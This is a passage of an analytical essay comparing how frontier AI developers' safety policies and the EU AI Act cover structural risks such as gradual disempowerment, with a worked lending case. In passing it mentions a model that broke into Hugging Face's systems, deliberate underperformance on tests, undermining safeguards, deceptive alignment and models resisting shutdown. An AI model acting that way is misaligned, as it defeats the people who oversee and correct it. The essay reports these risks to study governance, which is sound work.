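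OpenAI's fifth criterion also concerns what happens after an outcome, while Shah and colleagues' second definition of structural risk concerns how much time people have to prevent it. People might have decades to stop a gradual loss of control over their governments and still be unable to reverse it once it was complete. Such a loss would be structural by that definition and would meet OpenAI's criterion.

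Applied to four of the 2025 paper's structural risks, the criteria give mixed results.

| Structural risk | Instantaneous or irremediable? | Likeliest obstacle to tracking it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, gradual loss of human control | Yes, because it is permanent | Measurable: a test of one model would reveal little about it |
| Growing inequality | Probably not, if taxes and benefits could reduce it | The fifth criterion itself |
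| Misinformation | Doubtful | Net new: people already spread it widely in 2021 |
| A shift in the balance between attack and defence | Yes, if attacks do immediate damage | None: it falls partly under cybersecurity |

The entry on inequality assumes that states would keep redistributing income, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. If they are right, extreme inequality could become irremediable and meet the criterion after all.

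Measurability is a bigger obstacle than speed. OpenAI starts with what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and then asks how much harm could follow. Gradual disempowerment would come mostly from thousands of organisations using ordinary skills at once, such as planning deliveries or drafting regulations. The same model might do little harm in a country that kept people in charge but a great deal elsewhere, and no laboratory test of the model would show the difference.

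OpenAI has a second list, Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Some of them need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and gradual disempowerment is in roughly the same position. The current list contains long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Each is something a single model might do or help somebody do. OpenAI also plans its safeguards around "two of the main ways" harm can happen, a malicious user and a misaligned model. Shah and colleagues propose a plan for the same two areas.

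### Structural risks that OpenAI covers anyway

OpenAI addresses some structural risks without using the term. It warns that a model with High cyber capability, the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Its response includes restricting what users can do with the model and contributing to better policies and tools for cyber defence.

AI self-improvement is a less direct case. One way a model can reach the higher threshold, Critical, is by letting OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI worries that new risks would then appear faster than its oversight could catch them. Legislators would face the same difficulty, probably a worse one, but OpenAI doesn't mention them here.

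OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a rival's equally capable model blocks 50. Attackers would use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that blocking only 60 would add little risk. A third developer with the same rule could then lower its own safeguards to 55. Two of the three companies would have become less safe, but all would have kept their promises. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively in this way. OpenAI's rule limits how far it will lower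 its safeguards in response to a rival, but does little to prevent this collective decline.

### Why OpenAI moved persuasion

Persuasion is the clearest example of a risk that OpenAI removed from its framework. The first version, a beta, tracked whether a model might become exceptionally good at changing people's minds. At the highest risk level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

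In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework and didn't make it a Research Category either. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, said OpenAI would handle the risk through its Model Spec (its rules for model behavior), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI gives two reasons in the framework itself. The first is that "many of the challenges" require solutions "at a systemic or societal level", which is close to Shah and colleagues' remark that structural risks often need new norms or institutions. OpenAI lists some contributions of its own, including support for state bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of digital content. The second is that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI mentions its definition of severe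 harm in the same sentence, so the criterion may be severity, but it doesn't explain how persuasion falls short.

OpenAI assigns political manipulation and influence campaigns to other documents and teams. This isn't dismissal, because training a model to refuse manipulation requests and monitoring for campaigns are both technical measures. OpenAI is also more specific than Shah and colleagues, who leave structural risks to unspecified future work.

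OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the High threshold in a tracked category until its safeguards are good enough. After OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories, no level of persuasive ability would require it to hold a model back under the framework.

Some outsiders saw the change as a downgrade. Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), ran under a headline that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". That goes further than OpenAI's wording, which excludes the risk from one document and leaves it to others. But readers can reasonably infer that OpenAI worries less about a risk it no longer tests for before release.

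In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a societal response, but wrote that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He had been much gentler with Google DeepMind, accepting that governance wasn't its job. The two judgements are compatible if they depend on how much the developer can do. A company can test how persuasive its own model is, and OpenAI had already committed to tracking this, but no company can test whether a society is gradually losing control of its affairs. Still, Mowshowitz's objection to OpenAI would apply to any structural risk that a developer could partly reduce, and the 2025 paper lists several.

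At the same time, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked list to the Research Categories, and it justified this demotion more carefully, with claims specific enough for a reader to dispute. It explained that the necessary expertise is classified, fissile material is hard to obtain, and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It said it would consult American national security officials and prioritize research on nuclear risks.

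### Manipulation returns through the law

Thirteen months later, OpenAI again included manipulation in a safety document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework names four "systemic" risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and other campaigns to undermine democratic processes.

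OpenAI still treats manipulation differently from the other three, setting capability tiers for each of them but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring models in use may work better here than testing them before release. That seems fair for influence campaigns, since a message that is harmless on its own can be part of a campaign of thousands of messages. The argument is about which technical measure works best, so it also contradicts the idea that none works.

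The word "systemic" is misleading here because OpenAI uses it for the risks that the two sets of rules cover, whereas Bengio and colleagues use it for broad effects on work and autonomy. In OpenAI's document, loss of control means that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down *a model*. This definition would not cover a society whose citizens had gradually lost control of its institutions while every model remained under its owner's control. OpenAI's main example of severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". This is far below the threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but the word "incident" fits slow harms no better here than in the 2025 paper.

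OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the newer document does not replace the five criteria. The criteria may change soon, however, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and a separate, unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

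The changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reported so far concern safeguards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* lists stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards during development and more computing power for understanding how models reason. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. A sudden event like a break-in gives a company an obvious occasion to revise its rules, which a slow structural change may never do.

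### Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks

Anthropic limits the scope of its Responsible Scaling Policy by stating its purpose. When it announced version 3.0 in February 2026, it called the policy "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems" (Anthropic, 2026). The newest version, 3.4, took effect in July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

Whether a safety policy covers a structural risk depends more on the source of the harm than on its severity. If gradual disempowerment is as serious as Kulveit and colleagues think, it belongs in any policy on catastrophic risks. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes Anthropic's policy as covering potentially catastrophic risks "from its models". A harm that comes from many companies' models working as intended isn't clearly a risk from any one company's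 models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under the policy, covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and new chemical and biological weapons. Here too, each danger begins with what a particular model can do or might try to do. This is a scope limitation, since a policy for one company's models can reasonably cover only those models, and it implies nothing about whether engineers could help with other risks.

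Anthropic does take other AI companies into account. The July edition begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic also writes on its policy page that it wants its approach to risk governance to be "exportable". A company that persuades its rivals to adopt a safety rule changes the conditions in which they all compete, which is one of the few things a single developer can do about a race.

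GovAI hopes that other companies will copy the regular risk reports in version 3.0 but worries that some will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. By the same reasoning, a plain statement that a policy doesn't cover structural risks would be better than a vague promise to address them.

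### Do companies justify their exclusions?

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

Scores run from 0 to 100 per cent. A framework gets 0 per cent for a subject it doesn't mention, 10 per cent for a bare acknowledgement and 50 per cent for moderate coverage. One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The team took each framework at face value and ignored other documents, so a company could score badly despite doing good work that its framework doesn't describe.

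Overall scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. One criterion is whether a company documents its reasons for excluding kinds of risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, scored above 10 per cent on it.

Two of those three results need some care. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, so the score doesn't apply to the current version. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. An independent scorer would be more convincing, though the G42 score may still be right.

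Cohere, the language model developer with the lowest overall score, gives a reason for some of its exclusions. It excludes radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of AI systems that act or replicate on their own, arguing that studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack clear theories of how harm would happen. Stelling and colleagues still gave it no more than 10 per cent on the criterion.

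The low score is understandable. Immature research justifies uncertainty about how likely a danger is, but it is a poor reason to leave the danger out, since better research might show it to be serious. Cohere's argument would justify deferring the danger if the company said what evidence it was waiting for. OpenAI had a similar lack of evidence about nuclear weapons but kept the subject as a research category.

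Meta published a rule for choosing risks but did not explain how it applied the rule. OpenAI says that Meta's framework helped inform its own five criteria. Stelling and colleagues credit both companies with stating criteria, but add that neither explains why the excluded categories fail to meet them. OpenAI's passage on persuasion lacks this explanation, although its account of nuclear weapons may have earned the company some credit.

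A company could score well on this criterion without having thought about structural risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a framework should cover four kinds of risk, much the same as the usual ones: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI that does AI research. Only Google DeepMind's framework covers all four. None of the four is structural in the 2025 paper's sense, so even critics judge the frameworks mostly by how well they cover the dangers of individual models.

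The frameworks also lack a reliable way to add new kinds of risk. No company scored above 10 per cent for committing to look for them. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks. It could reveal an unexpected dangerous skill, but it is unlikely to reveal that a thousand companies have all handed their decisions to similar models.

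### Silence

Microsoft and Amazon are typical of the rest. Each scored 10 per cent or less for explaining its exclusions, which means its framework barely mentions the question, if at all. The table classifies these companies by the reasons they give.

| Developer | What it leaves out | Classification | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Persuasion, from April 2025 | Assignment | It names the rules and investigations that will deal with the risk |
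| OpenAI | Other risks that fail its five criteria | Scope limitation | The criteria apply to one framework, and OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many lesser harms |
| Anthropic | Risks that are not catastrophic or do not come from its models | Scope limitation | The limit follows from the policy's purpose |
| Cohere | Nuclear and radiological risks, and AI that acts or replicates on its own | Scope limitation, of the "not yet" kind | It blames the state of the research |
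| Meta | Risks outside its chosen categories | Silence about the reasons | It states criteria but doesn't show how the excluded risks fail them |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Risks outside their chosen categories | Silence | They explain little or nothing |

Silence is the hardest of these to interpret. A company may say nothing about structural risks because it has never considered them, because another team handles them, because its lawyers advised against extra promises, or because it thinks engineers can't help. Readers can't tell which, and they have no stated reasoning to dispute. Shah and colleagues open themselves to more criticism by naming the risks and explaining why they left them out.

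Some developers have no framework to examine. Stelling and colleagues list six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one but had not done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one.

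## What does each reading commit a developer to?

When a developer explains why it left out a risk, other people can test the explanation. If the developer says the risk was outside the scope of one plan, they can check whether its safety claims stay within that scope. If it says engineering can't help, they can look for engineering work that would reduce the risk.

Most of these commitments are about consistency and are not promises. Someone who says nobody has checked a bridge for lorries hasn't promised to check it, but can't then call it safe for all traffic. Shah and colleagues don't list the commitments that come with their exclusion, so most of them are inferences from what each reading means.

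### Commitments under scope limitation

On the scope-limitation reading, a developer should do four things.

| Commitment | Why it follows | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Limit safety claims to the risks covered | The developer hasn't examined the others | Inferred, with support from Shah and colleagues' definition of a safety case |
| Say where the other risks are handled | Otherwise the developer has simply dropped them | Inferred. Shah and colleagues mention only "future work" |
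| Watch for change | The reasons for the exclusion may stop being true | Inferred from their treatment of goal drift, where they name a capability to watch |
| Revisit the decision | Watching is pointless if nothing can follow from it | Partly stated. They call the whole approach "exploratory" and expect it to evolve, but don't apply this to structural risks |

A developer can watch for change by checking whether its own reasons for excluding structural risk still hold, without monitoring the whole of society. Given Shah and colleagues' reasons, relevant changes would include a law that set a standard for AI companions, a political decision about what a solution should achieve, or another research group's tested approach to gradual disempowerment. After any of these, the company could still decline to do the work, but it would need a new reason.

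Many developers already accept similar duties for other risks. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, signatories must explain why a model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would fail. They must update their report if one of those conditions occurs, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models. A developer could explain in the same form why it excludes structural risks, though the Code doesn't require it to.

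### Why two safety cases don't make a system safe overall

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for "a given application in a given environment", a definition Shah and colleagues take from a British defence standard. They describe safety cases for misuse and misalignment, but not for structural risks.

Suppose a developer completes both and shows that misuse and misalignment each have at most a 1 per cent chance of causing severe harm. The chance of severe harm from one or the other is then at most 2 per cent, but the chance from any cause could be far higher, because nobody has put a limit on harm from other causes. Shah and colleagues expect severe mistakes to be even rarer, which makes the possible difference smaller, but they give no estimate for structural risks.

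Nor can a developer reuse the same arguments for structural risks. Each of them concerns what one model can do, or would do.

| Argument | What the developer tries to show | How a structural harm could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model lacks the skills to cause severe harm | Thousands of organisations use its ordinary skills at once |
| Red-teaming | Attackers can't easily get past the safeguards | There is no attacker |
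| Supervision | Overseers would notice a harmful output and step in | No single output does the harm |
| Incentives | Training gave the model the intended goal | Many organisations pursue goals that are harmless one at a time |
| Understanding | The model produces only safe outputs | Outputs that are safe one at a time add up |

Shah and colleagues come close to saying this. They write that examining a model is enough to assess misalignment, but that for structural risks, as for misuse and mistakes, "we have to look at the broader deployment context to establish safety". That context can change while the model stays the same. A safety case written for the first bank to automate its loans, when its staff could still overrule the system, may no longer hold for the fiftieth bank.

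This commitment is easy to meet. A developer can say that it has judged the risks from misuse and misalignment acceptable, name the risks it hasn't assessed, and release the model. Carmakers call their cars safe without first proving that cars won't cause congestion or warm the climate, but buyers know roughly what "safe" covers in a car advertisement, and transport ministries visibly deal with traffic. People don't yet have a similar understanding of what "safe" covers for AGI, and no institution visibly deals with its wider effects.

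### Commitments under dismissal

On the dismissal reading, a developer has to defend a claim about the world, which makes the position harder to hold than the out-of-scope one. It does leave the developer with nothing to watch and no decision to revisit. No major developer has publicly taken this position, so any account of what it commits a developer to is an inference.

To defend the claim, a developer would have to show that none of the measures researchers have proposed would make the harm less likely or less severe. If even one worked, the developer could make only a narrower claim, for example that engineering can't help with inequality, which wouldn't justify excluding the whole category.

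A developer that dismissed structural risks as non-technical would also have to stop claiming that its technical work helps with them. Shah and colleagues say twice that alignment research will help with structural risks, and such a developer would have to delete both passages. It couldn't present its work on strengthening society's defences as a contribution either, at least where those defences affect the balance between attack and defence.

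A developer that thinks only institutions can help must also accept that institutions will set the rules. It could still object that a particular law was badly drafted, but it couldn't argue that governments should hold off because companies are already dealing with the problem, since by its own account companies can't.

This last commitment is in some tension with the rest of the position. Governments can't regulate the use of AI well without knowing how people use it, and developers hold much of that information. Suppose a developer monitored the use of its model and told a regulator that most of a country's lenders relied on it. If the regulator acted on that information, the monitoring would have reduced the risk. Monitoring is a safeguard around a model's use, so the developer would have provided evidence against its own position by cooperating with the people it said should take charge.

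### Who takes up the risk?

Both readings leave structural risks to somebody else. Under scope limitation, that could be another team, whoever writes a later paper, or researchers elsewhere. Under dismissal, it is governments, courts and regulators. Either way, the developer's statement isn't evidence that anybody has accepted the job.

The named recipient of a handover has to know about it and have the power and information to act. A finance ministry may have the power to limit automated lending but not know how many lenders use the same few models. A developer knows which customers use its own model but has no authority over lenders that use other models.

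*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on who should answer for harm from advanced AI, cites research on the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The research found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". Safety problems persisted although the industry complied with its formal rules. The comparison is imperfect, because somebody was clearly responsible for the reactors, whereas responsibility for structural risks is often unclear. A well-worded scope limitation could become another formality that everybody observes while the risks persist.

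### A worked case

Suppose that many organisations hand their decisions on loans, jobs and public services to AI systems, until none of them can go back. Assume also that the systems are accurate and do what their owners want, because Shah and colleagues would class a model's bias against some applicants as misalignment, and their plan would cover it.

At first, one lender buys a developer's model to score loan applications, and the lender's loan officers can overrule the scores. Nothing harmful has happened yet, and one lender's choice wouldn't matter much. Under scope limitation, the developer owes the lender a plain account of what its safety testing covered. It may say that the model resisted attempts at misuse, but not that automated lending is safe. Under dismissal, it owes the same account and should also be ready to explain why nothing in the model's design will matter later.

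Within a few years all five lenders in the region have automated. Two use the developer's model, and the other three use rival models that were trained on much the same data and reach the same decisions. Each lender accepts 30 per cent of borderline applicants, such as people with irregular incomes. When five sets of loan officers judged independently, the chance that all five refused such an applicant was 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so 83 per cent could find a loan somewhere. Now that the five systems agree on everybody, only 30 per cent can. Each lender still accepts as many borderline applicants as before, and a test of any one system would find nothing wrong with it.

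Under scope limitation, the developer now has to act on its promise to watch, if it made one. It can see that two lenders depend on its model, and it should tell them or the financial regulator what identical decisions can do. Under dismissal, it has to maintain that no change to its model would help. That claim is weak here, because the developer could let its two customers decide borderline cases partly by chance, each drawing separately. An applicant would then face three independent decisions instead of one, and the chance of getting a loan would rise from 30 to about 66 per cent, even though the three rival systems hadn't changed.

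The arithmetic is exaggerated, because real loan officers never judged independently and real models wouldn't agree on every applicant. Lenders might also refuse the option because the scores identify slightly better customers even among borderline cases, or because they don't want to tell applicants that a random draw decided the outcome. Still, the developer could test the idea in a simulation within weeks. If it worked, this structural risk would be partly a technical problem.

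Next, the organisations stop employing people who could do the work. The lenders dismiss their loan officers, employers in the region close their recruitment departments, and the local council shuts the office where residents could appeal to a person about their benefits. Suppose scoring an application costs €1 by machine and €25 by hand. A lender with 40,000 applications a year would pay €960,000 more to return to manual scoring, while its four competitors would have no added cost. No lender will switch back alone, which makes this a structural risk by the first definition in the 2025 paper.

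The developer's original safety case is now out of date because it described a lender whose staff could overrule the model. A developer that had only limited its scope owes a new assessment and has to reconsider its reasons for the exclusion. It may still conclude that lenders and regulators have to take the lead, but it can no longer present that as a forecast. Under the dismissal reading, the developer has to cooperate with the regulator. If the regulator wants every lender to keep enough trained staff to handle a tenth of its applications, the developer can dispute the fraction but not the regulator's right to decide.

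Finally, voters choose a government that wants people to make these decisions again, but the trained staff have left, and switching off the models would stop lending, hiring and benefit payments the same day. The developer could retrain its model to follow new criteria, which would help if the government only wanted different decisions, but it couldn't supply the staff. Under scope limitation, the developer would also have to admit that the "future work" was never done. Under dismissal, it could only obey whatever rules the government could still enforce.

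On either reading, a developer's commitments matter most after someone can see the harm and before the staff have left. A developer that waits for proof of severe harm before reconsidering the question will act too late.

### Where the law decides the scope

In the European Union, a developer of the most advanced models can't choose which risks to consider. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The duty covers risks from the development, sale and use of these models, regardless of what a company has written about scope in a research paper.

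*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk by three features. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the models. *Recital 110*, which helps to interpret the Act, includes harm to democratic processes and economic security among its examples.

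Most developers show that they comply by following the code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta isn't on the list. A company may decline to sign, but it then has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same legal duty. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026.

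The Code gives signatories two ways to identify systemic risks, and they have to use both.

| Risks | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; harmful manipulation | Always treat them as systemic risks, then analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable |
| Society-wide risks such as concentration of power and harm to economic security, democratic processes, public mental health or non-discrimination | Draw on them when listing possible risks, then decide whether any of them is systemic for this model |

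*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, calls the four risks in the first row a "mandatory floor." So signatories must consider the societal risks but may conclude that none of them qualifies.

The lending case shows how much depends on that decision. Identical refusals by every lender in Europe would significantly affect the market and could spread at scale. The risk also grows with a model's reach, sets off other risks and is hard to reverse, all of which the Code counts towards a risk being systemic. It is unclear, though, whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Lenders have scored applications with much simpler software for decades, so a developer could argue that its newest model adds nothing. Somebody else could answer that only the newest models can replace the loan officers, the recruiters and the council's appeals staff together. Both seem to be good-faith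 arguments, and the law doesn't clearly settle which is right.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national rules, applies a similar test to lock-in and to dependence on a few model providers. Among other conditions, these risks count only if they could impair all or part of a sector and arise from the AI systems themselves, not from the structure of the market in general. The last condition will often be hard to meet, since a structural risk usually comes from both.

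If a signatory identifies the risk as systemic, it must write scenarios, estimate how likely and how bad the harm would be, and monitor the model after release. For the four mandatory risks, it must define risk levels by what the model can do. For other risks, it may use different criteria where such levels aren't suitable, which helps with gradual harms that no test of a single model would reveal.

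The signatory may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. This is awkward for a developer that dismisses structural risks as non-technical. If it believes that no safeguard could reduce an unacceptable risk, it can only restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

If the signatory decides that the risk isn't systemic, it must still explain how it decided in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public may see only a summary, but the AI Office can read the reasoning and question it, whereas nobody can require a research paper to explain why it excludes a risk.

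Critics think the mandatory list is too narrow. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension during drafting over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme risks or give equal weight to others. The four risks on the list are largely traditional AI safety concerns, with almost nothing about fundamental rights except under manipulation. The Code's "loss of control", like OpenAI's, covers only losing control of a model. In the last stage of the lending case, every model is still under its owner's control, so the mandatory category wouldn't apply.

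The Code does give some weight to interaction between systems. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes collusion or conflict with other AI systems, the number of businesses that use a model, and the balance between attack and defence. Its examples of safety measures include techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models and special protocols for communication between them. The independent experts who drafted the Code for the European Commission evidently thought engineers could do something about such harms.

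The lenders have duties of their own. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act treats an AI system as high-risk because of its use, for example in employment or essential services, whereas systemic risk concerns the capabilities of the general-purpose model underneath. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Even when they apply, each lender will answer for its own system and each developer for its own model. If the five lenders use models from three developers, no company has a duty to assess all five together, so the law can override a developer's choice of scope and still leave a gap where the structural harm occurs.

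### Does a research paper commit anybody to anything?

An obvious objection is that the 2025 paper is research, and researchers don't bind their employer by describing their work. Shah and colleagues call it "a roadmap rather than a solution" and a research agenda. They also write that Google DeepMind implements its misuse strategy through a separate document, its Frontier Safety Framework. If every research paper created obligations for the company behind it, companies would soon stop publishing them.

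The objection is right that Google DeepMind does not promise in its paper to review the exclusion, so the company would not break its word by never doing so. Watching for change and revisiting the decision require staff, money and a manager who will act on the result, and only the company can provide those.

It is much weaker against the commitments to consistency, which apply to any author. A researcher who reports that a drug is safe for adults hasn't promised to test it on children, but neither the researcher nor the manufacturer can use the result to call it safe for everyone. Shah and colleagues also present their paper as more than a few people's research. They write that it lays out "Google DeepMind's approach to mitigating severe risks from AGI", and they give this as their reason for leaving governance out. It would be odd to accept the paper as the company's position when it explains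 that exclusion, but treat it as private research when somebody asks what follows from the exclusion.

Voluntary documents can also have legal effects that their authors didn't intend. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry weight in American negligence law, because courts ask what was reasonable and not only what was usual. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same logic, a developer that had described a danger in print would find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

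But that argument is weak for structural risks. A person who sues for negligence normally has to show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's failure. By the 2025 paper's first definition, changing one system wouldn't have prevented a structural harm, and almost any developer could use that in its defence. Duties that apply before the harm, like those in the EU, suit these risks better than lawsuits afterwards.

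The EU's rules also limit the objection because they don't treat a model as general-purpose AI while a company uses it only for research, development or prototyping before putting it on the market. A paper about models that don't exist yet therefore creates no duty under the rules. Once the company puts a model on the market, it has to consider societal risks, even if its researchers left them out.

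## Has Google DeepMind acted as if the risks were out of scope or dismissed?

Since April 2025, Google DeepMind has mostly acted as if structural risks were out of scope. Its researchers have published technical proposals for some of them, which suggests they think engineering can help. But the company has turned hardly any of this work into rules for its own models.

Later technical work on a structural risk is evidence against dismissal. Hiring economists or policy staff is weaker evidence, because a company that thought only institutions could help might hire the same people. Silence is consistent with both readings. None of this can prove what Shah and colleagues meant in April 2025, since they may have changed their minds, and other teams may have taken up the subject for their own reasons.

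### Manipulation enters the Frontier Safety Framework

The Frontier Safety Framework is company policy, so a change to it is better evidence of the company's intentions than a research paper is. Version 2.0 was in force when the 2025 paper appeared. According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, that version covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned model hides its goals.

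Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably follow.

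Misinformation is on the 2025 paper's list of structural risks, so the new level looks like a step towards covering one of them. But the framework treats manipulation as misuse, so the level applies only when somebody uses the model to manipulate people. It wouldn't apply if millions of people gradually adopted one assistant's moral opinions without anybody planning it, which is another risk on the list. Shah and colleagues had already discussed persuasion under misuse, so the new level extends their plan for misuse rather than starting one for structural risks.

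For this level, the company recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model's weights, partly because manipulation does harm more slowly than other misuse and partly because society can defend itself. Shah and colleagues define structural risks partly by their slowness and exclude them partly because the remedies often depend on institutions. The company set a threshold for manipulation, which has both features, so neither feature is a sufficient reason for having no threshold for structural risks.

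A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new tests of manipulation involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In a post the following March, Google DeepMind (2026) explained that researchers recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to a group without AI, a group under "non-explicit steering" or a group under "explicit steering", then measured their attitudes again and looked for changes in behaviour. An experiment like this can test whether a conversation changes somebody's mind, but not what happens to a democracy when most voters consult the same few models for years.

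### The framework names structural risks

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, uses the term "structural risks", which version 3.0 did not. The term appears in the rules for models that can do AI research. The company warns that if such models speed up AI development, they could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks, and misalignment, misuse and structural risks "may reach a severe scale". Shah and colleagues had left open whether structural risks count as severe harm. Google DeepMind now accepts that they can, but it made the change quietly. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this was the only update to the framework without a press release.

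The framework sets two thresholds for these models. A model reaches the first when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the second when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. At either threshold, the company recommends stronger security for the model's weights and requires other safeguards, which may include limiting what the model can do, monitoring it and training it to be better aligned.

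These safeguards protect against thieves, malicious users and misaligned models. They would not give legislators more time to respond if a secure, well-aligned model made AI progress much faster.

The framework does require reviewers to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable before Google uses such a model to automate AI research. In principle, they could consider whether society can keep up. But the factors the company suggests, such as how likely users are to misuse the model and how often it misbehaves, have little to do with that question.

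The first threshold shows how a company might set one for a structural risk. It depends on what people have done with a model, so laboratory tests of the model alone could not settle whether it has been reached. Google DeepMind says it may use information about its own progress to decide. It could similarly set a threshold for the share of a country's lenders that rely on its models, although it would need other companies' figures to judge the whole market.

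Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which covers its strongest model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. So the condition under which Google DeepMind expects structural risks to become severe had apparently not been met. Outsiders may find such judgements hard to check. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the 217-page report in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), complained that he often had no way to tell what its scores meant.

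The report also assesses manipulation at some length. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons but none for manipulation. The framework requires extra safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, so the heading may be missing only because the model did not reach the one for manipulation.

Races between developers are a structural risk that the framework handles badly. Google DeepMind writes that its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Yet its reviewers may treat a release as less risky if a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, which lets competition weaken Google DeepMind's own safeguards. OpenAI's version of this rule requires the company to stay safer than the rival, but Google DeepMind sets no such minimum.

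### Research on economies of AI agents

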